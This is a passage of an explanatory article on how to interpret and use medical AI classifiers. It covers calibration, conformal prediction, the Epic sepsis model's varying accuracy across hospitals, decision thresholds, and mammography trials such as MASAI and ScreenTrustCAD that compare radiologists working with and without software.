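The most informative check is a calibration plot. An analyst sorts patients into groups by predicted probability, often ten of equal size, and plots the share who had the disease against the average prediction in each group. Perfect predictions would lie on the diagonal. ADNEX's curve was almost entirely above it, so the model underestimated the risk for nearly everyone. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between prediction and outcome, giving larger groups more weight. It depends on how the analyst groups the patients, and it doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low, so Van Calster and colleagues prefer the plot.

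The AUC does not reflect any of this because it measures only ranking. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, and dividing every prediction by 100 would not change it.

The usual repair is logistic recalibration, which is close to what machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling. An analyst takes local patients whose outcomes are known and finds the two numbers *a* and *b* that best fit

log(new odds) = *a* + *b* × log(old odds)

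Changing *a* shifts all the predictions up or down, and changing *b* spreads them out or pulls them together. Recalibration moved ADNEX's calibration curve closer to the diagonal. It did not change the ranking of patients, so it could not make the model better at telling malignant tumours from benign ones.

Dyrland and colleagues propose a more flexible repair, which they call a probability transducer. They treat the classifier like a laboratory test and work out what its outputs mean from cases whose answers are already known:

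1. Run the finished classifier on cases with known answers that played no part in its training. (Training cases won't do, because the classifier's outputs for them already reflect the answers.)
2. Record each output together with the true answer.
3. Estimate a smooth curve that gives the probability of the condition at every possible output, with a band showing how much the curve might move if there were more data.
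4. Look up each new output on the curve.

The estimation takes a few hours and happens once. Unlike logistic recalibration, it doesn't assume a particular shape for the curve.

The same calculation also gives the probability of each score among active and among inactive molecules. Dividing the first by the second gives the score's likelihood ratio. In these data 9% of the molecules were active, and a score of 0.3 raised that to 40%, a likelihood ratio of about 7. A chemist would be right to read 0.3 as "probably inactive", but the score is still fairly strong evidence that the molecule is active. She can also use the ratio to adjust for a different base rate. A unanimous vote has a ratio of about 116, so if only 1% of the molecules in a collection were active, and they were otherwise similar, a molecule with a unanimous vote would have about a 54% chance of being active instead of 92%.

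This kind of local calibration is slow in cancer screening because cancers are rare, with only 60 in the invented programme's 10,000 mammograms. The calibration curve would be least certain at the high scores, which matter most.

Even a perfect calibration plot shows only that predictions are right on average within groups. If 10% of the women given a 10% risk have cancer, that group may still include some women whose features put their risk at 5% and others at 25%. Van Calster and colleagues call a model strongly calibrated if its predictions are right for every combination of features, which they consider unachievable in practice. A radiologist who knows that biopsy clips produce false alarms can therefore improve on a well-calibrated score.

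### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty differently, by returning a set of possible answers, such as {melanoma, mole}, that is guaranteed to contain the true answer in at least, say, 90% of cases. It works with any classifier. An analyst measures how badly the classifier's output fits the true answer in each of a group of calibration cases, where the answers are known. She then finds a threshold that the misfit stays within in about 90% of those cases. For a new patient, the set includes every answer whose misfit is within that threshold, so an uncertain output produces a larger set.

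The guarantee assumes only that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that nobody could tell them apart except by chance. It is mathematically sound but weaker than a doctor might suppose. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, point out that the 90% is an average over all patients and isn't guaranteed for any one patient or group. In their hypothetical skin clinic, 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. The guarantee would still hold if the sets contained the right answer for 92% of the white patients and only 62% of the black patients.

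They found the same kind of gap between diseases when they tested the method on photographs of seven skin conditions. The sets contained the right answer as often as promised overall, but more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma, which is the reverse of what a dermatologist would want.

The problem is worse for rare diseases. In the invented screening programme, a procedure that returned {no cancer} for every woman would be right 99.4% of the time. It would satisfy a 90% guarantee but miss all 60 cancers. An analyst can avoid this by calibrating separately for women with and without cancer, but this requires enough confirmed cancers.

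Sets also give little information when there are only two possible answers. Mehrtens and colleagues note that a 90% guarantee is compatible with a single correct answer for 80% of patients, a single wrong answer for 10% and "could be either" for the other 10%. It would also be met by "could be either" for 90% and a single wrong answer for 10%, in which case every single answer would be wrong. Some researchers have kept only the cases with a single answer, expecting those to be more accurate. They often are, but only because confident outputs tend to be right more often. The guarantee doesn't apply to those cases on their own.

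When new patients differ from the calibration cases, the guarantee no longer applies. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a Covid-19 case study in which coverage was between 84% and nearly 100% in validation, close to the 90% target, but ranged from 12% to 100% on later data. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of brain-scan models, recommends giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patients, which helps if the analyst knows how the patients differ. Mehrtens and colleagues used a simpler method when coverage fell short on tissue slides from unfamiliar hospitals. They restored coverage by recalibrating on 1,000 of the new images.

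### When the scanner or the patients change

A likelihood ratio can also change from one hospital to the next. The best-known example is a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. It flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of those without, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. A flag therefore raised the probability of sepsis from just under 7% to about 12%. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had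 reported.

Some of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The strength of a flag depends on what it is meant to be evidence of. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of this first version with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

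Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tracked its performance over 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had all made this adjustment. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the team found the score at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from their rounded figures.

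| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 5 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 15 | 20% |

A score of 30 would count as a flag in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. As evidence of sepsis, a flag at MetroHealth was three times as strong as one in Oregon, but it was right less often because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

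Textbook examples, including the one with two clinics above, change the base rate and keep the likelihood ratio fixed. At these hospitals, both changed. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better with infections that begin outside the hospital and worse with complicated patients, who are more common at large referral centres. So the 64% in the invented clinic is right only if the likelihood ratio there is still 16. Women with symptoms may have more cysts and scars that cause false alarms, or larger cancers that are easier to detect, so the real ratio could be lower or higher.

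The figures in the table also refer to sepsis at any point in the visit. The software recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and the team found that between 3% and 5% of scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A nurse who sees an alert needs to know whether it indicates the chance of sepsis at any point in the visit or within the next 12 hours.

The strength of a flag as evidence can depend as much on the scanner as on the patient. When Blum and colleagues applied a single threshold to Swiss mammograms, a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 4 on the Siemens machine and about 14 on the Philips machine. The Philips flags were better evidence of cancer because they were rarer, but an unflagged Philips image was less reassuring. Separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens and 16 for Philips brought the ratios to about 7 and 10. The Philips images included only 35 cancers,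 so these numbers are rough.

Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, used Swedish mammograms and three AI systems to measure what happens when people set a threshold on one kind of image and use it on another. When they chose the threshold on images from GE machines and applied it to Philips images, false positives rose by between 63% and 442%, depending on the system. The reverse lowered false positives, but the systems also found 13% to 33% fewer cancers. Thresholds chosen on women in their forties more than doubled the false positives in the whole population.

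An AI system's recall rate can change even when the mammography machines come from the same manufacturer. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system would have recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those examined on an older one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British programme where the vendor's threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, but the programme needed separate thresholds for different versions of the machines' software because an upgrade had roughly tripled the recall rate.

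If only the frequency of the disease has changed, an analyst can correct for it by putting the new base rate into Bayes' rule. If a new scanner has changed the scores themselves, she needs new images with known outcomes. An expert may not know which has happened, because a sudden rise in flags could mean more disease or new software, and it takes months of follow-up to find out.

### When is the evidence enough to act?

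Whether a 9% chance of cancer is enough to act on depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability of the condition, *B* the benefit of acting when it is present, and *H* the harm of acting when it is absent. *B* is also the cost of a miss, since it is what the patient loses if nobody acts. Acting is better on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *H* / *B*

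If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the odds of disease must exceed 1 to 9 to justify acting, so the threshold is a probability of 10%. Van Calster and colleagues give this as a common threshold for ADNEX, which helps surgeons choose between extensive and conservative surgery. A surgeon who uses this threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated properly. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so they disagreed widely about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

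The same reasoning shows whether the model is worth using. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX would have spared 296 women with benign tumours an extensive operation and missed 20 malignant tumours. If a miss is nine times as bad as an unnecessary extensive operation, sparing 296 women outweighs about 33 misses. The model missed only 20, so using it is better than operating extensively on everyone.

In the invented screening programme, suppose that recalling a healthy woman for more images does one-fiftieth as much harm as finding a cancer does good. The threshold for recall is then about a 2% chance of cancer. Before any machine output, a woman's odds of having cancer are 1 to 166, so a recall requires a likelihood ratio of at least 3.3. A flag with a ratio of 16 is enough, but a score with a ratio of 1.3 is not. The same flag would not come close to justifying breast surgery, which does far more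 harm to a healthy woman. But it only has to justify the recall, because an ultrasound or a biopsy will supply more evidence before anyone considers surgery.

Developers often choose thresholds without considering the consequences of errors. Blum and colleagues used the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two as equally important, which amounts to setting the probability threshold at the base rate. The base rate in the Swiss data was about 0.6%, so using the index means accepting about 170 false alarms to find one more cancer. A screening programme might accept that trade-off, but it should do so deliberately.

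Sometimes no output can be strong enough to change an expert's decision. In one scenario that Dyrland and colleagues tested, pursuing an inactive molecule was so costly that a chemist should pursue a molecule only if its probability of being active was above 95%. The classifier, a random forest, could not give a probability above 93%, so the best policy was to reject every molecule without running it, even though its outputs were informative.

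The right threshold also depends on who receives the flag. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic responded to the Michigan study by saying a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, because it would produce fewer false positives. That is reasonable if each alert interrupts a busy doctor, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and would miss more at a higher threshold. For the newer version, Wong and colleagues suggest having a nurse check flagged patients at the bedside. A quick check does little harm to a patient without sepsis, so a 13% chance may well justify it. A doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics can wait for the nurse's findings.

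## What happens to false alarms in medical imaging?

Radiologists dismiss most false flags on mammograms before the woman hears about them. The best figures come from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a large Swedish trial. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, an early report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, covers the first 39,996 women whose mammograms the software scored. The software gave 2,875 of them its top score. Radiologists recalled 416 of these women for further tests, which found cancer in 208, and cleared the other 2,459. If none of the cleared women had cancer, the radiologists had removed about 92% of the false flags.

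Screening researchers usually count errors differently. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a false positive means a false recall, in which the service recalls a woman who doesn't have cancer, so a flag that a radiologist dismisses doesn't count. A trial can therefore report very few false positives even though the software raises many false alarms.

### Who can dismiss a flag

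Suppose the software flags a healthy woman's mammogram in a European screening programme. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which a second reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women.

The first radiologist can dismiss the flag as soon as she sees that it marks an old scar or a harmless speck of calcium. The woman being screened is unaffected, and the service loses very little time. At 50 mammograms an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume, reading a whole examination takes just over a minute.

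The second radiologist can disagree with the first. In the region where MASAI took place, the second radiologist sees the first one's opinion before giving their own, whereas in many other programmes the two read independently. Either can send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look at the images again and decide together. The meeting may delay the woman's result a little, and it takes up more time from specialists who are in short supply.

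If those at the meeting still suspect cancer, the service asks the woman to come back. The false alarm doesn't affect her directly until then. She may be anxious until the tests are over, and further X-rays expose her to more radiation. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), written for women in a British trial, describes the risk from that radiation as extremely small. The service has to pay for the appointment, the images and the staff.

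Doctors at the assessment clinic usually dismiss the suspicion after taking more images. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures from PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in the German programme. Without software, radiologists recalled 38.3 women per 1,000 screened and found cancer in 5.7. Of the biopsies, 59% found cancer. If each woman had only one biopsy, just under ten women per 1,000 had one. Further imaging therefore cleared nearly 29 of the 38 recalled women, and about four had a biopsy that found no cancer. With software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, and the number of women who had a biopsy that found no cancer stayed at about four.

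The pathologist who examines the biopsy sample is the last person who can dismiss a false alarm. By then the woman has had a needle in her breast and has probably lost sleep worrying. It is better to dismiss false alarms early, but anyone able to do that can also dismiss a correct flag.

### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious spots, disappointed American radiologists. The FDA cleared it in the late 1990s, approval for reimbursement soon followed, and clinics adopted it widely. Early studies had suggested that it made radiologists more accurate. But a member of the team that later examined its use in practice recalls, in a comment on the cardiologist Eric Topol's newsletter, that the improvement did not appear in routine screening.

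That team, led by Joshua Fenton, reported in 2007 that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after clinics introduced CAD. This means about 30 more false recalls per 1,000 healthy women. The biopsy rate also rose by about a fifth. Lång and colleagues point out that clinics detected more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, without a parallel rise in invasive cancers. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, although chance could explain the increase. Some in situ cancers would never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them did little to justify the extra recalls and biopsies.

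In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared digital mammograms that American radiologists had read with and without CAD. They found no improvement in accuracy either.

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so if a computer-aided detection (CAD) mark misled her, no second reader or consensus meeting could correct the mistake before the patient was recalled. This may be part of the explanation, but the older software was also less accurate than current products.

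Newer software still produces many false marks. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) summarises a study by Shahrvini and colleagues in which the software and the radiologists each wrongly flagged about 10% of examinations. The software marked nearly three times as many spots as the radiologists did, often harmless calcifications. The software and the radiologists shared only 13% of the false positives, so using the software mostly adds new false alarms to the radiologist's own.

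### The Swedish trial

MASAI tested a way of organising the reading as well as a piece of software. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without software. In the other group, Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined what happened next:

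- For scores of 1 to 7, one radiologist read the images, and the software showed no marks.
- For scores of 8 and 9, one radiologist read the images and could turn on marks around suspicious spots.
- For a score of 10, which 7.2% of the women received, two radiologists read the images and both could see the marks.
- For roughly the top 1%, the radiologists also had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

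The radiologists could see the score from the beginning, but they had to read the images before turning on the marks. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

The main results appeared in stages, the last and most important in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next one.

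| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
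| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with only seven more false recalls among more than 50,000 women. Using data from the first 80,000 participants, Lång and colleagues estimated that this saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, at 50 mammograms an hour.

The false recalls stayed level because radiologists often disagreed with the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1%, although they were instructed to recall all but the obvious false positives. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision. It is good evidence that letting the software decide would have led to many more recalls, but whether the radiologists were right each time depends on how many of the women they dismissed had cancer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography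 finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the team is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier images.

Only about a third of the false recalls among the first 39,996 women (208 of 617) were of women whose mammograms had the top score. Nearly all the others were of women with lower scores. Some of these women had reported a symptom such as a lump, and better software would not prevent their recalls, because the programme recalls any woman with such a symptom if her mammogram isn't clearly normal.

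The designers also hoped that the scores would influence the radiologists. A radiologist who sees a score of 3 should be less inclined to recall the woman for a faint shadow, and one who sees a 10 should look harder. The results are compatible with this, but the trial can't separate the effect of the scores from the effects of the marks or the reduced double reading. Lång told AuntMinnieEurope that her team is running the same software on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists handled similar cases with and without it.

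### What non-inferiority means here

Interval cancers were the trial's primary outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Before the trial, the team decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, given how much reading the new procedure would save. If the data could rule out an increase larger than this limit, called a non-inferiority margin, the new procedure would count as no worse than the old one on this outcome.

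The interval cancer rate with software was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial established non-inferiority.

The trial did not establish that the software reduces interval cancers. Lund University announced the result under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", and there were 82 interval cancers with the software against 93 without it. But a difference of 11 could easily arise by chance, and the confidence interval for the ratio includes 1, which would mean no difference. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also notes that the 12% reduction was not statistically significant. Encouragingly, there were fewer invasive interval cancers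 (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists using the software found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the interval, so the total number of known cancers was 420 with the software and 355 without it. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group. Chance may explain part of the gap. Radiologists using the software may also have found cancers that would otherwise have appeared at the next screening, as hoped, or cancers that would never have caused trouble. Finding harmless cancers (overdiagnosis) leads to unnecessary treatment, and it also raises the measured sensitivity because each one counts as a detected cancer.

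Hernström and colleagues report some reassuring results. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Each group had three in situ cancers of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be harmless. The next round of screening will be more informative, because radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the group screened with the software if it mainly brought diagnoses forward.

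Results elsewhere will probably differ somewhat from MASAI's. Its radiologists all worked at one unit, most were experienced, and they used one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Without AI, they recalled only about 2% of women, compared with nearly 4% in the German study. The Danish programme had more room to improve, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that false recalls there fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women with AI-assisted reading, while cancer detection rose. MASAI's comparison is more trustworthy than the Danish one because it was randomised.

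*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a study in Korea's national programme, where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Detection was 13.8% higher with the software, and recall did not change significantly. This suggests that the American experience with CAD need not repeat itself, although Korean radiologists may differ from American ones in how readily they recall women.

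### When software replaces one of the two readers

A programme can also have two readers for every mammogram and use software as one of them. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD tested this with 54,991 women. Two radiologists and an AI system read every mammogram without seeing each other's opinions, and any mammogram that at least one of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. Because each woman had all three readings, the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same women. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus software found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09).

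This arrangement halves the initial reading but creates more disagreements. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports that consensus discussions rose by 38%. It also cites a simpler replacement study by Marinovich and colleagues, in which discussions rose by 11% but total human readings still fell by 41%. So the discussions use up only some of the time saved. In MASAI, where software helped the readers instead of replacing one, the share of cases that went to consensus discussion hardly changed.

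The discussions in ScreenTrustCAD treated software and human flags quite differently. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives these figures:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled after discussion | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| Software and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
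| Software and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The discussions led to 46 recalls and about ten cancer diagnoses per 1,000 mammograms flagged only by the software, compared with 142 recalls and about five diagnoses per 1,000 flagged only by one radiologist. The radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman when a colleague had flagged her mammogram as when the software had, although the software's flags led to a cancer diagnosis about twice as often.

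The low recall rate could mean that the radiologists were good at picking out the few software flags that mattered, or that they dismissed some cancers because no human reader had seen anything. Follow-up for interval cancers should help to distinguish these explanations, since a cancer that radiologists wrongly dismissed is likely to show up later in the same breast.

Sossavi and colleagues studied such dismissals in an experiment. They had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first opinion came from the software in about half the cases and from one of five other radiologists in the rest. The second reader saw the first opinion as boxes on the image and could accept them, dismiss them or add new ones. For half the cases, the researchers told the second reader whether the boxes came from software or a person. The experiment used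 mistakes that the software and the first readers had actually made, unlike experiments that plant wrong advice.

The software's sensitivity was close to the human first readers' average, about 84%, because the team had set its threshold to match. But its specificity was only 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers. The second readers therefore had more false alarms to review when the software went first, and their final decisions were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 85.0% when a person went first.

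When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the software as if it came from a person. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew the source of the first opinion (19.1%) than when they didn't (13.6%). Healthy scepticism may explain some of this, and so may the kinds of mistakes that software makes. The radiologists dismissed 63% of the false marks on large calcifications, which are easy to recognise as harmless, but only 21% of those on harmless masses.

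The second reader also dismissed 13 cancers that the software had correctly marked, perhaps out of scepticism. Most were small masses or subtle asymmetries.

The experiment is more useful for comparing how readers react to software and human opinions than for predicting how many women a service would recall. When the researchers adjusted the results to a normal rate of cancer, the software-first arrangement would have recalled 208 women per 1,000, about ten times the Swedish rate, and the human-first one 168, about eight times the Swedish rate. The second readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the sample contained far more cancer than a normal worklist. One of the researchers works for the software's manufacturer.

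A British trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will compare both ways of using the software. The trial's official page, University of Warwick's *EDITH*, gives a planned size of 660,000 women at 30 screening centres. Government announcements round the number of women up to nearly 700,000. The trial launched in England in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

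The registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), describes three groups. In one, two experts read the mammograms. In another, software replaces the second expert. In the third, software scores the mammograms beforehand, as in MASAI, so that one expert reads those with a low score and two read those with a high score. Disagreements go to arbitration, where a third expert or a panel decides. In the third group, a case with a very high score also goes to arbitration even when the readers see nothing wrong, so one radiologist can't dismiss it alone.

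To limit false alarms, EDITH's researchers will accept at most two additional recalls per 1,000 women, a limit they agreed after consulting patients and members of the public. With about 220,000 women in each group, that allows up to 440 more recalls than with two human readers. They consider finding one additional cancer per 1,000 women a worthwhile gain. In MASAI, recalls rose by about 1.5 per 1,000, which would have been within the limit, and radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000.

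### False alarms during a colonoscopy

The harm from a false alarm depends on how quickly an expert can get better evidence. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and software can draw a box on the live video around anything that resembles a polyp, a growth that may turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit.

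In 2020, Cesare Hassan and colleagues counted the false alarms in recordings of 40 AI-assisted colonoscopies. They found about 27 per patient, mostly caused by the bowel wall. But the doctors dismissed most of them immediately, and dealing with them took about 1% of the time spent withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors do most of the inspection.

A breast screening service could not cope with 27 false alarms per woman if even a few led to a recall. A doctor doing a colonoscopy can move the camera and see the same tissue from another angle within seconds. A radiologist who is unsure about a mammogram can compare it with older images or ask a colleague, but she can't get a new view of the breast until the woman comes back.

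### Cancers that the software doesn't flag

A radiologist who only reviews flags can remove false alarms, but she has no chance of finding a cancer that the software left unflagged. The final sensitivity of such an arrangement is

sensitivity of the software × share of correct flags that the radiologist accepts

When a radiologist reviews only the images that the software flags, their combined sensitivity can never be higher than the software's. In the invented screening programme from earlier, the software flagged 48 of 60 women with cancer and 497 healthy women. Suppose a very good radiologist reviews only those flags, accepts 95% of the correct ones and dismisses 90% of the false ones. False recalls fall from 497 to about 50, but she finds only about 46 of the 60 cancers, two fewer than the software flagged. The 12 women with cancer whom the software didn't flag receive a normal result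 without anyone having looked at their images.

The radiologists at Johns Hopkins found many cancers that had no flag, but only because they read every mammogram.

People often summarise the safety of unflagged cases with the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that don't have the condition. Diagnostic Imaging reports a study in which this was 99.8% for Transpara's elevated threshold on ordinary mammograms. Cancer is so rare in screening that the value would be high for almost any software. At Johns Hopkins it was 99.6%, even though the software had left about half of the cancers unflagged.

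In MASAI, a radiologist read every low-scoring mammogram. Among the first 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, this led to six cancer diagnoses, or about one per 5,000 mammograms. At the rate Lång and colleagues assumed, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer. For scores of 8 and 9, radiologists found one cancer per 212 mammograms, or a little over four hours of reading.

Some researchers want to leave the lowest scores to the software because this would save most of the reading and miss only a small share of cancers. Michael Yao and Allison Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian proposal in which radiologists would read only the high-risk examinations. The proposal would cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In MASAI's early figures, skipping scores of 1 to 7 would have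 saved roughly two-thirds of the reading and missed six of 244 cancers.

Both calculations count only cancers that radiologists found. They leave out cancers that the software scored low and the radiologists also missed, which became interval cancers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version of Transpara in which 45% of interval cancers had received the top score at the previous screening. The rest had lower scores, so marks on the highest-scoring mammograms would not have helped those women. Some of these cancers were probably invisible or not yet there, but researchers who review earlier mammograms find highly suspicious signs in about 20% to 30% of all interval cancers.

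A radiologist who reads the unflagged images can still miss the cancers that the software missed. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, the first reader, human or software, missed a cancer in 52 cases. Second readers then looked at the whole image and found the cancer in 20 of those cases. These second readers knew they were in a study. A radiologist working through thousands of low-scoring mammograms, knowing that almost all are normal, may well find a smaller share.

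Services also learn about false recalls much sooner than about unflagged cancers. The assessment clinic identifies a false recall soon after the woman returns, and staff can count these recalls every month. Unflagged cancers may take years to appear, and EDITH's researchers plan to follow women for at least three years to count them. A manager who raises the threshold because of complaints about false alarms will see recalls fall almost at once, long before anyone can tell how many cancers the change has left unflagged.

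## How should the two judgements be combined?

A radiologist and a model each find cancers that the other misses, and each raises false alarms that the other doesn't. When their judgements differ, someone has to combine them into one decision. Psychologists were debating how to do this long before anyone trained a neural network on mammograms.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting how a person will fare. In clinical prediction, a professional thinks over the facts and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, a formula or table converts the facts into a forecast, and everyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer.

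Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the earliest comparison they know of, published in Illinois in 1928. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each of 3,000 paroled offenders were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in all of them, once critics had corrected an error in one.

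Grove later collected 136 studies, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. He counted a study as a win for one side only if the gap was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won 64 studies, the professionals won 8, and the other 64 were roughly level. In most studies the professionals had all the information the formula used, and more. Their training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies they won had nothing obvious in common. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%.

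These results concern how people combine facts, and they don't imply that professionals are bad at gathering them. A 1941 study used a formula to predict the outcome of electroshock treatment for 343 patients with schizophrenia. The formula's 30 inputs included psychiatrists' rather vague impressions of the patients. It was correct for about 81% of the patients, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. An expert's opinion can therefore be an input to a formula, as it is in several of the methods below.

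According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, Meehl had to convince psychologists that they needed to choose between clinical and statistical prediction. Many replied that they used both and that the two complemented each other. Grove and Meehl call this a "plausible-sounding, middle-of-the-road 'compromise'" that avoids the problem. If the formula predicts that a prisoner will reoffend and the psychiatrist predicts that he won't, the parole board can't follow both.

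Meehl allowed for one kind of exception. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. In these "broken leg" cases, a person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks. A radiologist knows such a fact when she recognises that the software has marked a biopsy clip. But people can also wrongly believe they have found an exception, and if they do so often enough, they would do better to follow the formula every time.

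### Averaging, multiplying and deferring

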